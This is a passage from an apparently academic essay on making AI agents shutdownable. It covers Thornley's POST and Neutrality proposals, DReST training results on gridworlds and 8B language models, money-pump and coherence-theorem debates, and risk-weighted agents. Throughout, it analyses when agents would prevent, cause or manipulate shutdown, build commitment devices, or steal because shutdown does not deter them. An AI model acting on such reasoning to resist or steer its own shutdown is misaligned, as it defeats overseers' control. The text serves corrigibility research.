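POST is compatible with Neutrality+, even though POST leaves the agent without a preference between any two lives of different length and Neutrality+ gives a score to every option the agent will face. The agent's preferences are incomplete over the set of all lotteries but complete over same-length ones. If competent agents face only same-length lotteries in deployment, as Thornley argues, they meet pairs of options with a preferential gap between them only in training, when designers offer them a choice between definite lengths.

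The gaps in the agent's preferences still affect what it does in deployment. If it preferred a long life worth 9 to a short life worth 4, it would have a reason to make the long life more likely. Because it has no such preference, and because of the condition on costly shifts, it is indifferent between leaving the button alone and manipulating it at no cost. If manipulating the button has any cost, the agent prefers to leave it alone.

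Thornley compares a neutral agent, one that does not rank lives of different length, to an expected-utility maximizer that is certain it cannot affect its chances of being shut down at each moment. The neutral agent can know exactly how to prevent shutdown and still not care about the change in probability. Armstrong's agent acts as if shutdown will never happen, so it writes machinery software that ignores shutdown commands. A neutral agent instead gives short lives a fixed weight, so it has a reason to write obedient software if its ranking of short lives takes into account the disaster that disobedient software would cause.

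Even in deployment, the agent is not literally an expected-utility maximizer, because it violates Independence. Suppose it will earn $1 at each of the first two timesteps, and a coin toss determines what it can earn at the third. After a bad toss, it earns nothing at that timestep and then shuts down. After a good toss, it can earn $3, but there is an 80 percent chance that people shut it down first. Before the toss, it can build a robot that reduces this chance to 20 percent.

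A short life earns $2 with or without the robot, but the average long life earns $2.50 without it and $3.33 with it, because more of the long lives follow a good toss. The agent therefore builds the robot. Suppose that running the robot costs 10 cents, but only after a good toss. After a good toss, the agent would rather not run it, since that loses 10 cents in a life of either length, but before the toss it still prefers to have the robot. Adding the same bad outcome to both options reverses its preference. Soares and colleagues found this problem, managing the news, in utility indifference.

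Thornley's main reply is that the agent must be able to bind itself in advance, and that doing so takes resources. If building the robot costs $1 however the coin lands, the agent no longer builds it, but in this example a cost below about 42 cents would not stop it. He adds that a neutral agent would use the method that takes the fewest resources, which people would probably notice easily because hiding it takes extra effort. Both points make the problem less serious, but a commitment that took few resources and was hard to notice even without being hidden would still be dangerous.

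### Training an agent to vary its length

If an agent can always tell which state it is in, ordinary reinforcement learning has an optimal policy with no randomness. To train an agent to choose randomly, designers have to hide some information from it. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) uses a reward function called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays the same environment many times, unable to observe or remember which trajectory lengths it chose before, and its reward falls if it keeps choosing the same length.

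In their experiments, the agents collect coins in gridworlds, small grids of cells with walls. Shutdown comes after a fixed number of moves unless the agent enters a cell with a button that delays it. In run i, collecting a coin of value c earns a reward of

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, and k is the number of lengths available. Dividing by m, the most coin value the agent could collect in a life of the chosen length, cancels out the advantage of a long life with more coins.

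Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the short one in its first two runs. In the third run, choosing it again multiplies the reward by 0.9, and choosing the long one multiplies it by about 1.11. If the agent always chose the same length, its rewards would fall to about a fifth of their original size by the 32nd run. An agent with a memory could alternate between the lengths. Without one, the best policy is to choose each with probability 1/2 and then collect as much as possible. Thornley and colleagues prove the general result that, over any series of more than one run, every optimal policy has the highest possible scores on two measures:

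- Usefulness is the expected share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen.
- Neutrality, as a score, is the Shannon entropy of the agent's choice of length. With two lengths, it is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time.

### Experiments on gridworlds and language models

In the 2024 experiments, simple agents learned to be both useful and neutral. But those agents navigated only one gridworld and learned separate action probabilities for each state, so the results are weak evidence of how agents would behave in new environments. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 others. No test grid was a rotated, reflected or shifted copy of a training grid. The agents learned through PPO or A2C, two standard algorithms,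 and the comparison agents received reward equal to the coins they collected. The table shows average test scores over five training runs.

| Agent | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

A Neutrality score of 0.75 corresponds to choosing one of the two lengths about 79 percent of the time, so the DReST agents still favored one length in many grids. Their higher Usefulness surprised Cullen and colleagues. The ordinary agents did better on the training grids, and the researchers suggest that random choice kept the DReST agents from overfitting to those grids.

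The first version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* gave language models gridworlds described in words, with multiple-choice answers. A later version uses more varied tasks and two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each of the 2,048 training prompts offers two short trajectories and two long ones, with one good and one bad option at each length. On 500 test prompts from new kinds of task, training raised Neutrality from 0.009 to 0.998 for Qwen and from 0.709 to 0.999 for Llama. Both models scored 1.000 on Usefulness after training.

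These tests involve choices between definite lengths, which Thornley expects agents to face only in training. It matters more whether models trained this way also refuse to accept a lower score at each length in order to change the probabilities of those lengths. To test this, the researchers wrote 500 prompts with the same structure as the example above of allowing and resisting shutdown, in which influencing shutdown raises the expected score but lowers the score for each length. The models had seen no lotteries in their DReST training.

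| Model | Mean probability of influencing shutdown, before and after | Share of prompts where influencing was the likeliest answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 → 0.297 | 0.594 → 0.006 |
| Llama | 0.418 → 0.227 | 0.530 → 0.000 |

This is a large change in the predicted direction, and added randomness alone does not explain it, since that would have moved Llama's probability up toward 0.5. But Neutrality requires a probability of 0, and if answers were sampled from these probabilities, Qwen would still influence shutdown about three times in ten. In an earlier test with a smaller Llama model, where influencing shutdown meant influencing a human overseer, the rate fell from 91 to 47 percent.

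Control prompts suggest that the two models learned different things. Qwen favored influencing shutdown when this gave a better score for each length, was close to indifferent when it left those scores unchanged, and weakly disfavored it when it lowered them, as Neutrality predicts. Llama was reluctant to influence shutdown even when this gave a better score for each length, so it may have learned something closer to an aversion to doing so. That might be good for safety, but it isn't evidence that POST leads to Neutrality. None of these agents could seriously resist shutdown, and Cullen and colleagues list testing more complex agents and environments as the next step.

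### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that neutral agents perform badly whenever they could do more good by running longer. He compares them to someone who reasons that they would be better off not paying taxes whether or not they go to jail for it. That person ignores that paying makes jail less likely.

His example is a gridworld in which the agent has two timesteps, or five if it presses the delay button. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins. An agent trained with DReST presses it only some of the time, yet can have a perfect Usefulness score, because the score compares each life only with others of the same length. Making the coins in the long life more valuable does not change its behavior. If a short life yields 2 and a long life 100, an agent that chooses each half the time averages 51. The loss has no upper limit in absolute terms, though with two equally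 likely lengths it can't exceed half of what the agent could have collected.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. To maximize the expected number of coins in such a grid, an agent would have to reliably choose the longer life, which would violate POST. Thorstad sees this as a compromise on the requirement that the agent pursue its goals competently.

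Thornley can reply that the tax dodger makes a mistake only because they prefer paying and staying free to not paying and going to jail. A neutral agent has no corresponding preference for the longer life. This reply defends the agent's rationality but doesn't address Thorstad's complaint, which is about what the agent's users lose.

A better reply is that the gridworld offers a choice between definite lengths. In deployment, people would decide how long a neutral agent runs, rather than the agent choosing at random. They could leave a useful agent running, and it could still make long-term investments. A neutral agent would also avoid damage that isn't shutdown. In one of Thornley's examples, a trash-collecting robot can cross a busy road immediately, with a 50 percent chance that a car disables it, or wait a timestep. It knows that people will shut it down at the fifth timestep either way.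 Crossing has an expected utility of 2 and waiting has 3, so the robot waits.

But the loss can be even larger in deployment if the agent's own conduct affects how long people let it run. Suppose the bank-balance agent can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and will earn another $100 if it is allowed to continue. The chance of continuing is 99 percent after honest work and 1 percent after theft, so the expected earnings are $100 for honest work and $3 for theft. A neutral agent steals, because theft earns a dollar more in a life of either length. The threat of shutdown, which would deter an ordinary agent here, has no effect on it.

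Thornley accepts this as a drawback of Neutrality. He answers that the agent also lets people shut it down, so they can retrain it to care about obeying the law. If stealing then counts for 0 instead of 2, honest work is better for both lengths of life. Retraining can fix faults that people notice and can correct in time, but it cannot undo the first theft, and a worse first mistake might be irreversible. An agent without POST could do just as much harm and then also resist shutdown, so the comparison depends on how often such agents would resist when it matters. Thorstad thinks the existing arguments have not shown that they would, so he doubts that the loss of performance is worth accepting.

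## Dynamic consistency: whether incomplete preferences can survive

An agent trained to satisfy POST might later stop satisfying it. According to a common argument, preferential gaps expose an agent to losses it can foresee, so a capable agent would replace the gaps with preferences. Once its preferences were complete, the Second and Third Theorems would apply to it again.

### Swapping one life for another

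Suppose an agent that satisfies POST expects a short life with 5 facts. Someone offers to swap this for a long life with 3 facts. If the agent accepts, they then offer to swap the long life for a short life with 4 facts. The agent knows about both offers from the start.

Each swap is between lives of different length, so the agent has no preference about either swap and may accept both. It then has a short life with 4 facts, although it could have had one with 5 by refusing the first offer. If it decides each swap by tossing a coin, this happens one time in four. Decision theorists call accepting both swaps a dominated strategy, meaning that it is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested an example with this structure in 1997.

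Money pumps are better known as an argument against cyclic preferences. Gustafsson (2022) describes an agent that prefers C to A, B to C and A to B. It trades A for C and C for B, then pays a small sum to get A back, so it ends up with what it started with and less money. This agent's preferences require each trade, whereas those of the agent with three possible lives only permit the bad sequence, and that agent could avoid the loss at either step without choosing anything it disprefers.

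Foresight alone does not protect the agent. Suppose it predicts that it would accept the second offer half the time. Accepting the first offer then gives it an even chance of a long life with 3 facts or a short life with 4. Under the conditions that Thornley adds to POST, the agent has no preference between this lottery and a guaranteed short life with 5 facts, because the possible lengths overlap only partly, so it may still accept the first offer.

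### The premise about the past

To conclude that the gaps are irrational, we need roughly four premises:

1. The agent knows every offer in advance and can predict its own choices, so we can't blame the loss on ignorance.
2. If the agent has no preference between two options, it may choose either.
3. Whether a choice is permissible depends only on the options the agent can still reach. This is Gustafsson's Decision-Tree Separability.
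4. A rational agent's preferences never permit it to follow a dominated strategy.

An agent that had the long life with 3 facts all along is clearly permitted to swap it for a short life with 4 facts. The agent at the second offer can still reach the same two lives, so by the third premise, Decision-Tree Separability, it is permitted to swap as well, even though it has already turned down 5 facts.

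*Money-Pump Arguments* presents money pumps for Completeness, Transitivity and Independence that Gustafsson considers compelling, and a weaker argument for Continuity. The arguments for Transitivity, Independence and Continuity assume Completeness. For example, an agent might prefer A to B and B to C but have a preferential gap between A and C. This agent violates Transitivity, but its preferences contain no cycle that someone could exploit. If the money pump for Completeness fails, the other arguments therefore do not apply to agents with gaps. *On Money-Pump Arguments* objects that all these arguments rely on Decision-Tree Separability, which an agent violates if it always follows the policy that was best from its original standpoint.

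### What the coherence theorems prove

Many writers on AI safety have made a stronger claim than Gustafsson's. They say that "coherence theorems" show that any agent we cannot represent as maximizing expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies. In 2023 Thornley examined the theorems they cite and argued that none of them proves this.

| Result | What it proves | Why it leaves Completeness open |
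|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann-Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker-Jeffrey theorems | Agents whose preferences satisfy certain axioms maximize expected utility | Completeness is one of the axioms, and dominated strategies play no part |
| Dutch book arguments | Agents whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | They concern beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | It concerns beliefs, not preferences |
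| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities that give every possible circumstance a positive chance | It assumes Completeness and Transitivity |

The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. It therefore doesn't apply to an agent with preferential gaps, and can't show that such an agent must lose anything.

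A commenter replied with a short theorem about an agent that puts a price on every move from one possible world to another and never pays more than it receives on a round trip. If the agent would pay to move from a first world to a second, and from the second to a third, it must demand payment to move from the third back to the first, because otherwise the round trip would cost it money. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cycles. The commenter himself noted that it also assumes Completeness, since the agent has a price for every move.

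The commenter mainly objected that Thornley defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly, because people often leave out some of a theorem's assumptions when they summarize it in ordinary language. That may be a fair defense of the people Thornley criticized, but Completeness is the assumption that matters for shutdown.

Another critic argued that the case for expected utility never depended on a single theorem, because it also rests on the success of theories built on it, such as control theory, learning theory and game theory. That success is a good reason to use expected utility when studying agents that pursue goals, but it is weaker evidence that an agent that starts with preferential gaps would lose them.

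### Remembering what one has passed up

Thornley proposes that an agent with gaps never choose an option it disprefers to one it has already turned down. Under this rule, an agent that has given up a short life with 5 facts would refuse the short life with 4 and keep the long life with 3. It avoids the loss without acting against its preferences, since it has no preference between the last two lives.

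Thornley argues that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming and it can predict its own choices. Suppose the agent has given up A and must now choose between B and C. If it prefers A to B, the rule excludes B, which conflicts with its preferences only if it prefers B to C. But then, by transitivity, it also prefers A to C. Since it prefers A to both remaining options, an agent with foresight would not have given up A to get them.

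The rule is a modest form of resolute choice, which Edward McClennen defended in 1990. Gustafsson spends a chapter arguing against resolute choice, claiming that a rational agent's preferences should not depend on what happened in the past. Thornley replies that even if this is right about rationality, it hardly matters for designing artificial agents. People can make plans and stick to them, and if engineers can train agents to do the same, money pumps give those agents no reason to complete their preferences.

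*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) gives a more general version of this reply. Under its rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, an agent first sets aside the plans that its present preferences exclude. It may then follow any remaining plan that was not worse than any plan available earlier. As with Thornley's rule, the past only narrows the choice between options that the agent's preferences already permit.

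Petersen proves that an agent's preferences cannot force it into a sure loss if they contain no cycle of weak preferences that includes a strict one. This holds even if the agent never looks ahead, as long as the result of each choice is certain. An agent that follows Dynamic Strong Maximality also avoids losses that its preferences merely permit, whether it makes a new plan at every step or uses backward induction. Under uncertainty, an agent that replans at every step has this guarantee only if the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The result for backward induction doesn't need this restriction.

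These results refute the claim that every agent with incomplete preferences is liable to follow dominated strategies, but they do not show that training will produce an agent that follows Petersen's rule. One critic argues that for any capable agent with gaps in its preferences, there is a similarly capable agent with complete preferences, which is often simpler because it does not need the rule. If training favors simpler agents, the gaps could disappear even though they cause no losses.

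### When the rule leads to resisting shutdown

Another worry is that an agent's choices will gradually come to look like those of an agent with complete preferences. Petersen calls this trammelling and illustrates it with a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it preferred hay, since it could just as well have chosen the water.

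Trammelling does occur when an agent discovers options it had not known about. Suppose the agent gives up a short life with 5 facts for a long life with 3, and only then learns that it could have a short life with 4. Petersen's rule makes it keep the long life, although it has no preference between that life and the new option. Petersen proves that, in a setting without chance events, such effects are limited. For an agent that satisfies POST and ranks all lives of the same length, the result implies that the choice between the best available life of one length and the best of another always remains arbitrary.

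John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, objected that this misses what matters for shutdown. Once an agent has picked a plan, it behaves as if it had complete preferences that favor that plan. If nobody presses the button in that plan, the agent might stop people from changing it. Petersen replied that an agent needs gaps in its preferences at the planning stage so that it doesn't mind shifts in the probability of shutdown. Other conditions in Thornley's proposal are supposed to stop the agent from interfering with the button, though Petersen had not yet worked out how an agent would behave if it satisfied both those conditions and Dynamic Strong Maximality.

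The three lives show that Wentworth's worry is real. Suppose the agent has given up a short life with 5 facts. It can now allow an early shutdown and have a short life with 4 facts, or give up one fact to prevent the shutdown and have a long life with 3. Without the rule, it might do either. But the rule forbids the short life with 4 facts, so the agent reliably gives up a fact to prevent its own shutdown.

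This depends on the lengths being certain. Suppose instead that every option leaves some chance of both a short life and a long one:

| Option | Chance of a short life | Facts, whichever length occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Original life | 98% | 5 |
| First swap | 2% | 3 |
| Second swap | 98% | 4 |

An agent that satisfies Neutrality now prefers its original life to either alternative, because it would discover more facts at each length. It refuses the first swap, so the money pump never starts. If it had to choose between the last two options, it would take the one with 4 facts and allow the likely early shutdown.

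More generally, Neutrality+ gives the agent a complete ranking of the options that Thornley expects it to face in deployment, so the rule about options passed up makes no difference to its choices among them. This reply depends on Thornley's claim that competent agents never treat any length of life as impossible. It also doesn't solve the dynamic problems that come from violating Independence, such as when an agent builds a robot before a coin toss and would rather not run it afterwards.

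### Gaining by completing one's preferences

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that an agent with incomplete preferences can do better, by its original preferences, if it completes them. They model such an agent as a committee whose members can each veto a trade. In their example, Wentworth and Lorell share a pizza. Wentworth prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while Lorell prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. Wentworth vetoes any trade from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell vetoes any trade from anchovy to pepperoni, so they may be stuck with mushroom even though both prefer pepperoni.

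They could agree to give up both vetoes and together rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. This might be a bad deal for Lorell if there were many more chances to trade anchovy away than to get it, so they make the agreement random. They choose the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before. The only change is that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom.

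The same method works for an agent that satisfies POST. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that it will have a short life with 4 facts and be offered a long life with 3. Otherwise, it will have the long life with 3 facts and be offered a short life with 5.

| Final result | Refuses both swaps | Always accepts the long life, and accepts the short life with 5 facts two times in three |
|---|---|---|
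| Short life, 4 facts | 40% | 0% |
| Long life, 3 facts | 60% | 60% |
| Short life, 5 facts | 0% | 40% |

The chance of a long life is the same in both columns, but the short lives now contain 5 facts instead of 4. An agent that satisfies Neutrality prefers the second column. Yet to get the second column, it must reliably accept a longer life with one fewer fact.

In the discussion of the post, Thornley replies that the veto, rather than the gaps, causes the loss. He proposes the Caprice Rule. Suppose we represent an agent with gaps by several utility functions, as with the scales for facts and money. Under the Caprice Rule, the agent never makes a sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good on every utility function and better on at least one. It chooses arbitrarily among the rest. For example, an agent that can trade a short life with 4 facts for a long life with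 3, and then for a short life with 5, will not keep the short life with 4.

This agent has to foresee the later trade. Thornley argues that an agent without this foresight has no reason to change its preferences either, because it doesn't know it is missing anything. Wentworth answered that an agent can think ahead without knowing which trades it will be offered. Thornley then extended the rule to uncertain offers. If the agent thinks there is a 50 percent chance of the later trade and would accept it with probability p, the first trade gives it a 0.5p chance of a short life with 5 facts, and otherwise a long life with 3. It can compare this lottery with the life it has now.

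In the example with the 40 percent chance, however, the uncertainty comes before the agent's first choice. The agent has not yet turned anything down when an offer arrives, so remembering the past does not help. It can get the better result by applying the Caprice Rule to complete plans before it knows which offer it will receive. But if a plan sometimes refuses each swap, the agent can improve it by accepting both a little more often, without changing the chance of a long life. The agent will therefore settle on a plan that always accepts at least one of the swaps. By Thornley's behavioral definition, always accepting a swap looks much like a preference between lives of different length.

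Wentworth and Lorell's argument is therefore stronger against choices that an agent plans in advance than against the original money pump. It still doesn't show that the agent will complete all its preferences, because the agent needs only a fixed response to certain offers, not a general ranking of long and short lives. Like the money pump, the example also uses definite lengths, which Thornley expects only in training.

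Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as a sketch and point out a weakness in it. The committee ignores the future when it trades, but considers the future when it makes the agreement. This would make sense if a designer or the training process set the preferences of an agent that does not look ahead. Thornley accepts that designers could gain by completing such an agent's preferences, but they could also choose not to. He is less sure about training, which might make gaps in the preferences hard to preserve.

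He also shows that completing an agent's preferences does not always help its designers. Suppose an agent that does not look ahead must choose between a short life and a long life, each with 4 facts. There is a 50 percent chance that choosing the long life would lead to an offer of a short life with 5 facts. Otherwise, choosing the short life would lead to an offer of a long life with 5. Whichever life the designers make the agent prefer, it has a 50 percent chance of missing a better life of the length it chose, the same chance as if it chose at random.

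Wentworth noticed that in all of Thornley's counterexamples, the agent never prefers to keep its preferences incomplete and is at best indifferent to completing them. Thornley conceded that this remains a problem. A neutral agent would prefer not to change its preferences if doing so took resources and brought no benefit at any trajectory length. But it would have no reason to resist a change that took no resources, or to prevent someone else from making the change.

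### Redescribing the agent

The AI researcher Max Harms makes a different objection. An agent that remembers what it has passed up treats the same two options differently depending on its history. If we include this history in the outcomes, a short life with 4 facts after turning down 5 is a different outcome from the same life without that earlier choice. Harms argues that an agent with gaps in its preferences and a rule against dominated strategies then amounts to an expected-utility maximizer over whole histories.

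Thornley answers that we can make any agent satisfy the axioms by redescribing what its preferences are about. For example, we could assign utility 1 to every history that an agent's rules permit and 0 to every other history. The agent would then always maximize utility, whatever the rules were. We learn nothing new about what the agent will do from this utility function. In particular, it gives us no reason to expect the agent to spend resources to stay on, because doing so gets utility 0 if the rules forbid it.

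Redescription also weakens the argument from money pumps. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. The agent has wasted its money if it cares only about flavors, but it may have got what it wanted if it cares about the sequence of trades. We must therefore decide what the agent's preferences are about before we can use a coherence argument to predict that it will change its behavior. Once we have decided, we can also find that its preferences are incomplete. For example, if an agent reliably chooses a short life with 5 facts over a short life with 4, but chooses at random between either of them and a long life with 3, then no utility function represents its preferences over those three lives.

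Thornley is right that a new description cannot make an agent resist shutdown. But Harms's point about history matters for POST, because trajectories in Thornley's framework already include the agent's earlier actions. After giving up 5 facts, the agent that follows the rule reliably chooses a long life with 3 facts over a short life with 4. Calling this a rule instead of a preference makes no difference to people trying to shut the agent down. By the behavioral definition, the agent prefers that long trajectory to that short one, so it violates POST.

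This does not make the agent's preferences complete, because its other gaps remain. The disagreement matters mainly for which preferences engineers should train agents to have. Harms wants to give agents preferences about their relationship with the people who oversee them, but Thornley doubts that engineers can reliably instill such complex preferences.

### Foresight and memory in the First Theorem

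The money pump for Completeness uses both foresight and Decision-Tree Separability. Of these two, Thornley's First Theorem needs only foresight, since its proof doesn't depend on what the agent turned down earlier. Rejecting Decision-Tree Separability therefore blocks the argument that preference gaps must disappear, but it doesn't weaken the First Theorem.

Whether resolute choice is compatible with backward induction depends on what we mean by backward induction. In its traditional form, the agent works out the best choice at each later point as if it had started there, which assumes Decision-Tree Separability. Thornley's Backward Induction condition requires only that the agent correctly predict what it would do. In the money pump, a resolute agent predicts that it would refuse the short life with 4 facts. It therefore sees the first offer as a choice between a short life with 5 facts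 and a long life with 3, and it avoids the loss whichever it chooses. Petersen's results confirm that resolute choice and backward induction are compatible. Backward induction avoids every such loss when combined with Dynamic Strong Maximality, but not when combined with a similar rule that ignores the past.

Even the predictive form of backward induction is open to question. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, note that backward induction assumes that an agent would still trust its own future rationality after acting irrationally. They construct a money pump against cyclic preferences that avoids this assumption. This objection has little force against the First Theorem, which requires the agent to look only one timestep ahead. The agent must still predict what it would do after actions it ends up rejecting, but an agent that could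 not do this would struggle to compare its options at all.

McClennen's form of resolute choice is stronger than Thornley's rule, since it can require an agent to carry out a plan against its present preferences. Doing so would violate the framework's assumption that agents never take an action if they prefer another available one. In principle, such an agent could prefer to keep running and still leave its button alone because it had planned to. But it would need a reason to adopt that plan. If it already preferred operation to shutdown when it made the plan, and satisfied the theorem's other conditions, it would have planned to choose Prevent.

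## Independence: attitudes to risk and deference to humans

Thornley's First Theorem uses two consequences of the Independence axiom, Better Chances and Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries, instead of the full axiom. Economists have described many agents that violate Independence, mostly to account for choices like those in Allais's example. Some of these agents still satisfy Better Chances, and the theorem's reasoning applies to them. Others violate Better Chances, but that is not enough to keep them from interfering with their shutdown buttons.

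### Deriving Better Chances

An agent satisfies Better Chances if it prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower one. Take chances of 0.9 and 0.5. Both lotteries contain at least a 0.5 chance of X and a 0.1 chance of Y, so they differ only in the remaining 0.4, which goes to X in one lottery and to Y in the other. Let Z be the lottery that gives X and Y in the proportions of the shared part, five to one. Then

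0.9X + 0.1Y = 0.4X + 0.6Z

0.5X + 0.5Y = 0.4Y + 0.6Z

By Independence, mixing in Z doesn't affect the ranking of X and Y, so the agent prefers the first mixture to the second exactly when it prefers X to Y. The same steps work for any probabilities p > q of getting X. The two lotteries then share a q chance of X and a 1 − p chance of Y, and differ only in the remaining p − q. The derivation does not use Completeness or Transitivity.

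### Betweenness

Suppose the agent prefers X to Y. Better Chances then implies that the agent prefers X to every mixture of the two (set p to 1) and every mixture to Y (set q to 0). A mixture therefore ranks between its two components, which economists call betweenness. Chew (1983) published a theory that satisfies this condition. Dekel (1986), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Preferences under Uncertainty*, replaced Independence with the requirement that a mixture of two equally good lotteries be as good as either, and obtained a representation that resembles expected utility.

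If preferences are complete, betweenness also implies Better Chances. For example, the lottery 0.9X + 0.1Y is a mixture with a 0.8 chance of X and a 0.2 chance of the lottery 0.5X + 0.5Y. It must therefore rank between X and 0.5X + 0.5Y, which places it above 0.5X + 0.5Y.

Betweenness is much weaker than Independence, and an agent can satisfy it while making the choices in Allais's example. Suppose an agent values nothing at 0, $2,400 at 0.96 and $2,500 at 1. It assesses a lottery by a weighted average in which the chance of getting nothing counts double. The lottery with a 1 percent chance of nothing is then worth

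(0.33 × 1 + 0.66 × 0.96) / (0.33 + 0.66 + 2 × 0.01) ≈ 0.954

so the agent takes the certain $2,400. In the second choice, the 34 percent chance of $2,400 is worth 0.197 and the 33 percent chance of $2,500 is worth 0.198, so it goes for the larger prize. Betweenness holds because the value of a mixture is always a weighted average of the values of its components.

Suppose this agent has a shutdown button, values operation at 10 and shutdown at 4, and gives the chance of shutdown twice the weight of the chance of operation. With the usual press probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, Prevent is worth 8.9, Leave 6 and Cause 4.3. The extra weight on the worse outcome changes the values but not the ranking.

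As stated, the First Theorem does not cover this agent, because the agent violates Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries. Two equally good lotteries can carry different weights, in which case the agent can care which of them is mixed with a third. But the proof needs this condition only to disregard the record of what the agent did to its button, so we can instead assume that trajectories differing only in this record are interchangeable in every lottery. With this change, the theorem covers every theory that respects betweenness.

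### Agents that weigh ranks

Chew and Epstein (1989), in *A Unifying Approach to Axiomatic Non-expected Utility Theories*, identify two main families of theories that keep Transitivity while generalizing expected utility. One family respects betweenness. The other is rank-dependent, meaning that the weight of an outcome depends on how it ranks among the possible outcomes. John Quiggin's theory of 1982 belongs to this second family, as does Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility. In Buchak's theory, a lottery with two outcomes is worth

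worse outcome + r(chance of the better outcome) × (better − worse)

where r is a function that expresses the agent's attitude to risk. If r(x) = x², a 50 percent chance of an improvement counts for only 25 percent, so the agent is cautious.

Suppose first that operation and shutdown are each a single trajectory, worth 10 and 4. Prevent is then worth 4 + 0.9² × 6, or about 8.9, while Leave is worth 5.5 and Cause about 4.1, so the agent prevents the press. It would do so for any increasing r, because rank-dependent agents respect stochastic dominance, meaning that moving probability from a worse trajectory to a better one always improves a lottery.

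The result can change when operation is itself a gamble. Suppose that operation has an even chance of being worth 16 or 0, and shutdown is worth 4 for certain. With r(x) = x², operation is worth 0.25 × 16 = 4, so the agent is indifferent between operation and shutdown. With more than two outcomes, the agent multiplies each step up in value from the worst outcome by the square of the chance of getting at least that far. Leave gives a 0.75 chance of at least 4 and a 0.25 chance of 16, so it is worth 0.75² × 4 + 0.25² × 12 = 3.

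| Action | Chance of a press | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 0.1 | 3.64 |
| Leave | 0.5 | 3 |
| Cause | 0.9 | 3.64 |

The agent is indifferent between operation and shutdown, yet it would rather manipulate the button in either direction than leave it alone. An agent that satisfied all the First Theorem's conditions would have no reason to do this. The agent may even cause a shutdown when it prefers operation. If a successful operation is worth 20 instead of 16, the agent values operation at 5 and shutdown at 4. But if people would press the button with probability 0.8, and the agent could lower this to 0.7 (Prevent), leave it unchanged (Leave) or raise it to 1 (Cause), then Prevent is worth 3.25, Leave 3.4 and Cause 4, so the agent chooses Cause.

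Thornley claims that acting sensibly under uncertainty requires Better Chances. This is convincing when each outcome is a single trajectory, since violating Better Chances then means refusing a higher chance of a better trajectory. It is less convincing when the outcomes are gambles. People usually manage to act sensibly, even though experiments have found widespread violations of betweenness (*Violations of the betweenness axiom and nonlinearity in probability*, 1994).

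### A favorite chance of being shut down

Violating Better Chances can make an agent leave its button alone in some situations. Suppose an agent values a press probability of p at

4p + 10(1 − p) + 16p(1 − p)

The first two terms are the expected utility of the lottery. The last term is largest when the chance of a press is 0.5, so the agent also values the uncertainty itself. As before, Prevent lowers the chance of a press to 0.1 and Cause raises it to 0.9.

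| If people would press with probability | Prevent | Leave | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10.84 | 11.56 | 6.04 |
| 0.8 | 10.84 | 7.76 | 6.04 |

The agent leaves the button alone in the first case and prevents the press in the second. Its favorite chance of a press is 0.3125, and it tolerates human control only while people happen to keep the chance near that number. If people were too reluctant to press, it would make a press more likely. For example, it would raise a chance of 0.1 to 0.5 if it could, because it values a chance of 0.5 at 11 and a chance of 0.1 at 10.84.

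No other formula of this kind would make the agent reliably leave the button alone. Suppose people would press with probability 0.3 and the agent could raise this to 0.6. To choose Leave reliably, it must prefer 0.3 to 0.6. If people would instead press with probability 0.6 and the agent could lower this to 0.3, it must prefer 0.6 to 0.3. It can't have both preferences, so at best it lacks a preference between the two chances. This argument assumes Option Set Independence and that the agent doesn't care how the chance of a press came about, but it doesn't use Better Chances. An agent could therefore always prefer Leave only if it violated one of the first two assumptions.

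The agent's restraint may also disappear when it learns more. The operators may already have decided whether to press the button, in which case the probability of 0.3 reflects only the agent's ignorance of their decision. If the agent then learns that they will press it, Leave is worth 4 and Prevent 10.84. Critics have long charged that agents who violate Independence are dynamically inconsistent in ways that others can exploit. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) reports this charge and the economist Mark Machina's reply that it relies on an additional assumption. That assumption is in effect Decision-Tree Separability. A resolute agent could reject it and keep to its plan of leaving the button alone, but only if the plan covered the case in which the operators decide to press.

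### The off-switch game

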